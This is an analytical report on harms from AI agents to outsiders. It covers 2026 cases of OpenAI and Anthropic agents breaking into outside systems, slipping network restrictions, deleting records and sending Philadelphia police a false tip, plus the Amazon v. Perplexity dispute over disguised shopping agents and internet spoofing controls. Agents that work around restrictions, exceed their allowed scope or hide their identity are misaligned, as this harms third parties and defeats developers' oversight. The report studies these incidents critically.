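- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
- Check that the exercise has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when they cannot complete a task.
- Monitor the run as it happens, and stop it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

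The third practice corrects a weakness in the July prompts, which told the models that there was no internet access but not what to do if they found a connection.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The July search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and reported no other case of similar severity.

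OpenAI's stronger limits failed on 20 September. An agent in training had to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored collection of web pages. The search tool returned nothing useful, and a misconfigured network restriction let the agent question a chatbot on the live internet. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's admission that its case for the run's safety had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped the run, said it would not resume training that model, and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had tested the repair.

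The harm to the chatbot's operator was probably slight, but the review that followed the Hugging Face incident was turning up many other cases. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* puts the data under review at roughly 50 petabytes and quotes OpenAI as saying that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". The Hugging Face incident remained the most severe case OpenAI had found.

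### A false police tip and the October restrictions

Anthropic had meanwhile extended its search to tests in which models were supposed to use real websites. On 28 September it found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid it to submit forms. On 18 July the model opened a police website for unsolved murders and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. It asked the police to get in touch but, as ITmedia reports, left the name and contact fields blank.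 The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

A rule outside the model would probably have stopped the tip. OpenShell, for example, can let an agent read a site but not submit anything to it. A better instruction might also have helped, though in another case in the same report, Haiku 4.5 submitted a different form after its instructions had told it to stop before that step.

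Anthropic published these cases on 9 October with several others. A research model that could not open a practice version of a government application form submitted a form on the real website. Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after a scientific tool there returned an error. Other models obtained data that websites charged for. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins.

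Even so, Anthropic responded with its broadest restriction, cutting off the live internet for all internal evaluations until it is confident that its safeguards and monitoring work. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, the company plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger isolation.

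Two weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. Agents in training still use browsers and other applications, but these connect to what OpenAI calls an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the policy will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not say what those safeguards would be.

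OpenAI had already begun the change before announcing it. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company says it removed live access over several months, and the run that failed on 20 September was already supposed to be offline. After September, OpenAI mainly strengthened the barrier and put more effort into testing it.

### How long the harm went unnoticed

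| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Had the outsiders noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Yes |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | April at the earliest | 24 July | No, at the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | Unclear |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | No, though a filter had marked it as spam |
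| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | Within about 15 minutes | Unclear |

Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had detected the intrusions, although Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them. The Philadelphia police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. Of the four outsiders whose position is reasonably clear, only Hugging Face noticed without being told, and the attack on it involved hundreds of agents.

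One in four is a very rough estimate from a tiny sample. It is more likely to be too high than too low, because it omits incidents that neither side discovered. The earlier example assumed that outsiders detect harm half the time. With detection at 0.25 and the same chances of attribution (0.6) and recovery (0.8), the borne share falls from 0.24 to 0.12. The $40,000 control would then save the firm only $29,600 a year, although it would still save everyone together $100,000.

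Late discovery lowers the borne share further because evidence disappears. Anthropic did not notice the false tip for 72 days. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of tracing an agent halves every 60 days as organisations delete their logs. After 72 days, that chance has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.26, and the borne share to about 0.05. The losses may grow over the same period, since an intruder can keep using stolen credentials until their owner changes them. A long delay can therefore make a control more valuable to society but less valuable to the firm paying for it.

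Detecting an incident did not reveal its source either. The public registry removed the harmful package after about an hour, but that did not lead anyone to Anthropic. The police had the false tip in their records all along, but none of the reported details would have identified its sender as an AI agent.

In most of these cases the developer detected the incident by reading its own transcripts, then told the people affected that its agent was responsible. Doing this, like marking an agent's requests, works against the developer's narrow financial interest. In the example, the share the developer bears for an incident rises to 0.8 once it has reported it.

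The delay between finding an incident and reporting it was much shorter. Anthropic identified the first three break-ins on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. It took nine or ten days to report the tip. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it did so on 8 October, after completing technical checks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* quotes the police calling the overall delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

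OpenAI's September incident shows how much live monitoring can speed up detection. ynet reports that the alarm went off within about 15 minutes and that an employee acknowledged it about three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work as intended, and staff were unsure whether they were supposed to end the run. The run continued for about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. That delay could matter more to an outsider under attack than how quickly the alarm went off.

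### Why the companies acted when they did

OpenAI's disclosure best explains Anthropic's first response. Anthropic says OpenAI's report prompted its search, which began two days later, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Gizmodo observes that the break-ins might otherwise have gone unnoticed, which seems plausible because one dated from April and another from January.

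Anthropic did not publish its own incidents until a week after that first stop, so press coverage of them cannot explain it. Anthropic ended the test behind the false tip after finding the tip but before telling the police, so their complaint cannot explain that decision either. Bad publicity may have had more influence on the October restrictions. By then Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, was reporting growing concern about agents interfering with government websites and healthcare data.

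Government attention is a more plausible explanation for the later events than for the earlier ones. Some of Anthropic's October cases involved federal, state and local agencies, and the company briefed the White House about them. Both October announcements came after the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House accord in September. A company under this kind of attention had good reason to show that it controlled its agents, though none of this proves that officials caused the restrictions.

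Fear of a worse attack clearly influenced OpenAI. SecurityWeek reports that the August delays resulted from the Hugging Face attack and from internal tests suggesting that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. An attack by a more capable model could harm far more people and threaten OpenAI's own systems or its freedom to release the model. Anthropic's October decision suggests a similar concern, because the company imposed its widest restriction after its mildest incidents. It was probably reacting more to what the incidents suggested about its models than to the losses they had caused.

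The role of staff pressure is less clear. Many Anthropic employees and some of its leaders signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of AI development. On 31 August, Anthropic described the letter as recent, so it probably came after the first pauses. The letter was also more about the industry's speed than about test agents' network access. Employees may have pressed for stricter limits in private, but the published timeline offers little evidence that they did.

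The companies also restricted access for their own benefit, to prevent reward hacking. Anthropic found that training environments that reward this kind of cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour elsewhere. It deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments, and in simulations the model was willing to attack outside systems to score well. A company might therefore keep its agents off live websites even if it did not care about protecting those websites.

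OpenAI had started removing live access well before October, so the timing of its announcement, two weeks after Anthropic's, does not show that it copied Anthropic. OpenAI more clearly influenced Anthropic in July, when its disclosure led Anthropic to look.

### What the restrictions cost

| Company | What it paused or gave up | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Two weeks, announced in August |
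| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Still on hold when it announced the pause |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | From late July; resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| Anthropic | Some public evaluations that use live websites | Dropped or moved offline in October |

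OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also had to build a collection of stored pages, and it has reserved substantial computing power for agents that continually search its defences for weaknesses. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given a total dollar cost for these measures.

In an effort that began in April, Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer, before Anthropic knew of any break-in, so this effort should not be counted as part of what Anthropic gave up to protect the outsiders in these cases.

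In April, Anthropic feared that well-resourced attackers would target its new Mythos model, so it carried out a large and expensive security programme. It reduced the number of accounts with access to the model and to customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. By Anthropic's own account, the programme did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other companies, which left open the route through which strangers came to harm.

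Axios also notes that neither company stopped developing new models. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and both firms resumed once they judged they had fixed the problem.

### Whether outsiders can check the repairs

Gizmodo accuses the leading laboratories of "paying lip service" to a coordinated slowdown while they continue to train and release models. Other critics want regulation so that the public does not have to rely on a company's own account of what its agents did and whether it has fixed the cause.

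Anthropic's record supports them. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, after further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, it withdrew much of that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims. It added that the model that reached the company's database had deleted records. Anthropic found the fourth break-in only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR for an upcoming outside review.

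Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by late October. According to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported on 23 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks earlier.

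These reviews are more credible than self-assessment, but the companies agreed to them voluntarily, and a deploying firm with something to hide could choose not to invite reviewers.

### Training and testing without the live web

Some people at the laboratories think outsiders underestimate how hard it is to disconnect an agent. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained that almost every post he wrote drew five to ten replies telling him to unplug the models. He explained that training requires many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments.

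Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating data centres from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams to wherever the data centres are, such as Iowa. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. OpenAI's approach avoids relocating staff because they can still connect from outside, while the agents cannot connect out. This leaves the separation incomplete. OpenAI says it needs some external connections to run and supervise its experiments, and it has to prevent agents from using them. Adler's point about acting alone still applies, because outsiders remain exposed to every other company's agents.

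OpenAI maintains that its models do not need the live internet for training or for most evaluations. Some evaluations do need it, because a stored page cannot show how an agent reacts when a shop sells out halfway through an order or a website's owner asks it to leave. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how much realism is worth the risk. If a laboratory never tests a model on live websites, the first live test may come when customers start using it, and the websites' owners will bear the consequences of anything the laboratory missed. A small supervised test with the owners' consent would avoid much of this problem, though it would cover far fewer sites.

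### What applies to customers' agents

The break-ins are a poor guide to what an ordinary firm's agent will do, because the tests told the models to attack something, and hardly any business gives its agent that task. Anthropic also tested its product safeguards against the three break-ins it studied in depth. It found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and that the automatic checks in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for.

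The October cases are more relevant because they involved ordinary work, such as filling in forms and running a scientific analysis, and nobody had asked the models to attack anything. Anthropic attributes most of them to what it calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Customers' agents run into broken forms and error messages every day. Filters that look for hacking would probably not have flagged a polite message to the police.

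How often such things happen when customers use the agents is unknown. Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that an agent sends a false form once in 10,000 runs. A firm that runs its agent 50 times a day would see this about once every 200 days and might regard it as a freak event. Across a thousand such firms, agents would send five false forms a day.

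Neither company's restriction changes what customers' agents can reach. OpenAI's applies to training, and its users can still browse the live web. Some business customers can choose a version of ChatGPT's search that reads only stored pages, and a few regulated ones get it by default. OpenAI warns on its help page that stored pages may be missing or out of date, and it doesn't commit to a schedule for refreshing any particular page. Firms may accept this for agents that summarise research, but not for agents that book flights.

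An ordinary firm that deploys an agent is also less likely to discover what the agent has done. Anthropic found the false tip because it had kept the transcript and reviewed it ten weeks later. A firm that deletes transcripts after a month could not have found it.

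## Amazon v. Perplexity: agents on websites that refuse them

Unlike most of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into in 2026, Amazon noticed when an agent from the AI search company Perplexity began shopping in its online store. The agent is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and shops for people through their own Amazon accounts. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, blocked the agent and, in November 2025, sued.

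The dispute concerns two outbound controls that Perplexity could have built into Comet. The agent could identify itself to the websites it visits, and it could leave when a site refuses it. These controls would mainly benefit the websites, and Perplexity argues that the controls would harm its users.

### How Comet shops

Judge Milan Smith describes how the agent works in the main appeal ruling, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does. When a user asks Comet's agent, the Assistant, to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser contacts Amazon. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that such an agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person, so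 it works whether or not the site's operator wants it there.

Each request a browser sends includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon alleges Comet sent the same string as Chrome. A string that identified the agent would have let Amazon block it, and Smith considers Perplexity's decision not to send such a string central to the dispute.

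On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity's chief executive a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), setting out Amazon's version of events. According to the letter, Perplexity was placing orders for customers in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent in the store and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. The letter alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

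The companies disagree over whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent string after that first block. But according to the appeal ruling, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that its store did not allow Perplexity's AI products, so Perplexity knew of the refusal from the start. By contrast, the programmers whom AI Village's agents emailed had no chance to refuse in advance.

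### The rulings so far

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Federal district court in California | Barred Comet's agent from password-protected parts of Amazon while the case continued |
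| By 17 March | Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court | Put the ban on hold |
| 4 August | Ninth Circuit | Overturned the ban |
| 10 September | Ninth Circuit | Rejected Amazon's further attempt to restore the ban |
| By 1 December | Federal district court | Cut back Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about iPhones and iPads proceed |

In March, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She put Amazon's loss well above $5,000 by counting the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she also ordered Perplexity to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. At the hearing she had indicated the decision was close.

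An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit found against Power Ventures, a company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite that consent, and that the company broke the law by continuing to use the site after a cease-and-desist letter.

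In August the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity, finding that the user rather than Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company, and the judges treated the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges did not count this as access. They noted that the court in the Power Ventures case had simply assumed that the company had accessed Facebook. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

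Because that point settled the appeal, the judges did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a site's refusal. They also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and whether a company with more control over its agent might count as accessing the site. A company whose agent does the same shopping from the company's own servers might therefore fare worse in court than Perplexity did with Comet, although the agent would affect Amazon in the same way.

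Amazon then asked all the judges of the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was contradicted by Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

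At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the lawsuit. The claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads survived (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*), but Amazon still has to prove them. If Comet relies more on Perplexity's servers on those devices than on a desktop computer, Amazon may be able to argue that the August ruling does not cover them.

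### The case for each company

Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide whether to deal with a middleman. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which sell airline seats. The comparison has some force, because a customer who receives the wrong item will probably complain to the shop, even if an agent placed the order. In Kaba's letter, Amazon also says that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and does not let customers add a product to a delivery already on its way to them.

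The letter cites researchers who found that attackers could trick Comet into stealing data or visiting phishing sites. Such an attack is harder for Amazon to recognise when the agent is disguised as Chrome, because a hijacked agent then looks like a customer shopping normally. Amazon adds that it had to trace Comet's activity and build defences, then do both again after the workaround. It says Perplexity could have spared it this expense by identifying the agent.

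The appeals judges thought the evidence of harm was weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon. The judges considered a worse shopping experience more abstract than the harms that had justified bans in earlier cases. They also thought it unclear how much customers would blame the Assistant for that experience, since the customers had chosen to use it.

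Perplexity bases its case on the customer's right to use their own account. In a blog post reposted by Sneos (2025), the company argued that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" because it acts with the user's credentials, permissions and rights. In court it compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide where to click. But if a site may refuse any software that makes choices for a customer, it could also refuse a tool that compares prices or hides advertisements. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity similarly warned in its appeal brief that platforms could use criminal law to block competing technology that their own users had chosen to install.

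Perplexity also says that Amazon is protecting its advertising. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's remark that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping rival agents out, since it launched its own in 2025. But its advertising complaint also serves advertisers. eMarketer's *Perplexity appeals Amazon ban on its shopping agent* reports Amazon's argument that it has to detect and filter out advertisements shown to agents before charging advertisers. Otherwise, they would pay for advertisements that no person saw.

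### When a refusal should count

Amazon is a third party here, but not all of its losses justify a control. Suppose, with invented figures, that Comet ignores a sponsored blender and buys a similar one for $5 less, and that Amazon loses a $3 advertising fee. Blocking Comet would save Amazon $3 and cost the shopper $5. In the earlier inequality, the $3 belongs in T, the loss to third parties, and the $5 in c, as useful work that the control prevents, so the control would do more harm than good. If Amazon's engineers instead spend $3 per order tracing a disguised agent, nobody gains from that expense. Perplexity could prevent it almost for free by naming the agent, provided Amazon did not then use the name to block it.

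Some refusals deserve respect without proof of harm. Ana Ruiz, the baker in the earlier example, did not have to explain why she wanted no more sales emails. Each message takes up her attention, and the sender loses very little that it had a right to when she refuses. Amazon's store, however, is open to the public, and its refusal also limits what customers can do with their own accounts and which companies can compete for their business. That seems a good reason to ask Amazon for evidence of harm before giving its wishes much weight.

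Amazon's request that Comet identify itself is easier to justify than its request that Comet leave. Knowing which orders came from an agent would help Amazon investigate fraud and bill advertisers correctly without harming the shopper. Perplexity objects that users' privacy depends on their agents being indistinguishable from them, but Amazon already knows who the logged-in shopper is, and a label needs to name only the software. Perplexity's stronger objection is the practical one that a label would let Amazon block Comet, since Amazon has said it wants to decide which agents may enter.

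### What robots.txt and Web Bot Auth can do

The oldest way for a site to refuse automated visitors is robots.txt. This file sits at a standard address on the site and can set different rules for each named crawler (a program that collects web pages, for instance for a search engine). A cooperative crawler reads the file first and obeys it. Under the internet standard for robots.txt, these rules are not a form of access authorisation, so a crawler that ignores them meets no technical barrier. Suppliers of agents can also argue that the file does not apply when a user has requested the visit, as Perplexity does in its documentation about fetching pages for users.

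Web Bot Auth, the marker that agents can attach to their requests, deals with the separate problem of forged names. An agent's operator publishes one cryptographic key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers the site's name and an expiry time. The site then checks the signature against the published key.

| Signal | What the sender has to do | What the site can verify |
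|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Name its software truthfully | Nothing, because any program can copy the text |
| robots.txt | Read the file and obey it | Whether a visitor it recognises went to a forbidden page |
| Web Bot Auth | Sign each request with its secret key | That the holder of that key signed a recent request to this site |

A valid signature does not show that the user approved a purchase or that the agent will behave well. Signing also works better for agents that run on their supplier's servers, where the supplier can keep the key. Comet runs on users' computers, where somebody could extract a shared key and use it to impersonate Comet, so Perplexity would have to give each copy its own key or sign requests on its servers.

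Both methods fail if the supplier does not cooperate. It can send its agent to pages that robots.txt disallows, and it can omit the signature that Web Bot Auth relies on. People's browsers do not sign their requests either, so a shop that refused all unsigned requests would turn away nearly all its customers. The shop has to look for other signs of an agent, such as unusually fast or regular clicks, and some human customers will show the same signs.

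### How crawlers and agents treat refusals

Cloudflare, which sells protection against unwanted bots, tested Perplexity's search service in 2025. It created new websites whose robots.txt files barred all crawlers, then asked Perplexity questions about them, and Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, visits continued under a user-agent string that imitated Chrome. It estimated 3 to 6 million such requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawlers. In the same test, OpenAI's crawler read robots.txt and stopped. Perplexity disputed the findings, saying Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

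TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots for access, measured bot behaviour more widely. It reported that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Both companies profit from concern about bots, and their figures mostly describe crawlers that read pages, not agents that buy things.

The 2026 evidence on agents is mainly about whether they identify themselves. The AI Agent Index found that most of the 30 products it covered had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI. OpenAI is an exception, since it signs its ChatGPT agent's web requests. Amazon had the same complaint about Meta's assistant Muse, which launched on 8 September 2026, as it had about Comet. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require agents to include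 identifying text in their requests, and that Muse did not.

Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* describes three safety controls Meta placed on Muse: an isolated virtual machine, user confirmation before sensitive actions, and a second agent, Sentinel, that must approve whatever Muse sends online. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* adds that Muse pays with a single-use card and that Meta says it cannot see users' passwords. These controls mostly protect the person who uses Muse. Sentinel could in principle enforce a site's refusal, but Meta declined when Amazon asked it to remove Amazon's store from Muse.

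### Why an honest agent loses customers

Suppose, again with invented figures, that two companies each sell a browser with an agent to 100,000 people for $60 a year, and that 10% of users would switch to whichever browser can shop on Amazon. Suppose also that Amazon blocks every agent that identifies itself and doesn't detect the others.

If both companies identify their agents, Amazon blocks both agents and nobody switches. If only one does, it loses 10,000 users, worth $600,000 a year, to its rival. If neither does, both agents get in and again nobody switches. Each company therefore earns $600,000 a year more by hiding its agent, whatever its rival does. The companies earn the same when both hide their agents as when both identify them, so they have little reason to agree with each other to identify them. When both hide their agents, the burden falls on Amazon, which has to look for them.

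A penalty could change a company's decision to hide its agent. If the company had a 30% chance each year of having to pay, the penalty would need to exceed $2 million to outweigh the $600,000. The August ruling probably lowered that chance for browsers like Comet. Amazon easily detected the agent and attributed it to Perplexity, but it has so far recovered nothing. A small shop probably couldn't detect such an agent, and even if it did, it could hardly afford a lawsuit.

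The penalty for honesty is smaller in practice than in the example, because Amazon finds some agents that hide. It found Comet in August 2025, and it began blocking Muse less than two weeks after the launch. Hiding may give an agent access only briefly, although Comet's alleged return within 24 hours suggests that a determined supplier can extend that access. Amazon also reduces the penalty when it blocks every agent, because users then cannot switch to one that works. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

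A site can do more by rewarding agents that identify themselves. If Amazon admitted these agents and caught even half of the others, a supplier would be better off identifying its agent even without the threat of a lawsuit.

### Access by agreement

Some companies already give agents approved access. According to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent*, Muse can connect directly to services including Gmail, Ticketmaster and Shopify, but Amazon does not let any outside agent shop in its store. Kaba's letter invites AI companies to discuss how they could improve shopping for Amazon's customers. Until such talks produce a deal, Amazon refuses access to any agent that its supplier identifies.

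The agreement that Amazon says it reached with Perplexity in November 2024 would have been a contract of this kind, keeping agents out of the store until both sides accepted terms. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity made this promise, it may have a claim against Perplexity itself. Amazon's Conditions of Use are harder to enforce against an agent's supplier. According to the message that Muse's users see, Amazon's customers have agreed to those conditions, so it may be the shopper who breaks them. The appeals judges said that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms for users. Amazon could presumably close the accounts of people who shop with Comet, but it would lose their purchases.

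Amazon also has an agent, Buy for Me, that buys products from other brands' websites. According to Digital Trends, Amazon says the service identifies itself and lets brands opt out. That is better treatment than Amazon says it received from Perplexity and Meta, but an opt-out leaves each brand to find out about the agent and object. Amazon itself complained that Meta had not asked for permission before Muse entered its store.

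## Source address validation: how internet providers adopted a control that protects others

Amazon wants the makers of shopping agents to accept limits that mainly benefit Amazon. Internet providers have faced a similar request since at least 2000. A provider can block data that its customers send under a false address, which prevents those customers from taking part in certain attacks on other networks. The provider pays for a check that benefits outsiders. Researchers have spent two decades measuring how many networks run this check and testing ways to persuade the rest, but hardly any such evidence exists yet for AI agents.

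### How a router stops a forged packet

Computers send data over the internet in small units called packets. Each packet carries a source address and a destination address. Routers, the machines that pass packets along, need the destination address to deliver a packet but can do so even if the source address is false.

Suppose an attacker wants to take a hospital's website offline. The attacker sends millions of short queries to thousands of public DNS servers and writes the hospital's address in the source field of each one. The servers send their answers, which are much longer than the queries, to the hospital. The answers fill the hospital's connection, and nobody can reach the site. Engineers call this an amplification attack. The hospital sees traffic only from the DNS servers, and the servers' logs show the hospital's address instead of the attacker's.

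The attacker's internet provider can stop the attack at its own router. If the provider gave the attacker an address between 192.0.2.0 and 192.0.2.255, a packet from the attacker with the source address 198.51.100.7 must be forged, and the router drops it. This check is source address validation. The provider can keep a list of valid addresses by hand, or the router can check whether it would send a reply to the packet's source address over the connection the packet arrived on.

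Ferguson and Senie (2000) set out the recommendation in *Network Ingress Filtering*. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as Best Current Practice 38 but has no power to make providers comply.

### Why a provider may not bother

A provider that blocks forged packets from its own customers is still exposed to forged packets from other providers' customers. CAIDA, an internet measurement centre at the University of California, San Diego, calls source address validation "categorically incentive-incompatible" because it mainly helps other networks.

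A provider that filters out forged packets saves little on traffic, because they are a small fraction of the total. In March 2004, a member of a North American network operators' mailing list argued that filtering would recover its cost by saving time on security incidents. Sean Donelan replied that networks that had deployed it saw no net savings (quoted in Diliberto, 2004). This is one engineer's statement, but it fits the low adoption that researchers later measured.

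Filtering can also break legitimate traffic. A company that buys connections from two providers may send packets through one with addresses it normally uses with the other. A strict filter would drop those packets, and the customer would soon complain. Engineers are still working on filters that handle such cases better. Scaglione (2025), in *Source Address Validation (SAV) Deployment and Operational Practices*, mentions new variants that were being standardised.

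In the adoption condition, the provider's own loss F is close to zero. The share of victims' losses that it bears is also close to zero, because a victim can rarely trace forged packets to the network that let them out. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) point out in *SAVing the Internet* that a provider's customers usually cannot see whether it filters, so filtering does not improve its reputation. They add that attacks remain possible as long as even a handful of networks do not filter.

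### How many networks filter

CAIDA's Spoofer project tests whether networks validate source addresses, working from inside each network. Volunteers install a program that sends packets with false source addresses to the project's servers. If one of these packets arrives, the volunteer's network did not filter it. The program repeats the test up to once a week and whenever the computer joins a new network.

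*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) compared results from 2006 and 2019. The last column below comes from counts in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* in November 2026. IPv4 and IPv6 are the older and newer systems of internet addresses. A network here is an autonomous system, a set of addresses under one organisation's routing policy.

| Share that let forged packets out | May 2006 | Year to August 2019 | Year to November 2026 |
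|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 address blocks | 18.3% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| IPv4 networks, in at least one tested part | 20.4% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| IPv6 networks, in at least one tested part | Not reported | 32.1% | 29.0% |

The IPv4 figures leave out tests from behind a home router that shares one address among several devices, because such routers often replace the false address themselves. The samples also differ, since the 2006 figures come from one week in which a technology news site encouraged its readers to run the test, and the later ones come from whoever had the program installed. Testing the same network more often also makes finding a gap more likely. A change of a few percentage points therefore means little, but the figures give no sign that the problem is disappearing. In an article published by the Internet Society (2013), the project had estimated that about 25% of networks permitted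 forged packets.

One simple form of filtering may even be getting less common. Some addresses are reserved for private use and should never appear as a source on the public internet. A router can recognise them from a short list that rarely changes. *Martians Among Us* (2025) examined 84 sets of measurements and found a clear rise in the number of networks that passed on packets with these source addresses. The paper partly attributes the rise to networks using more private addresses internally as public ones ran out.

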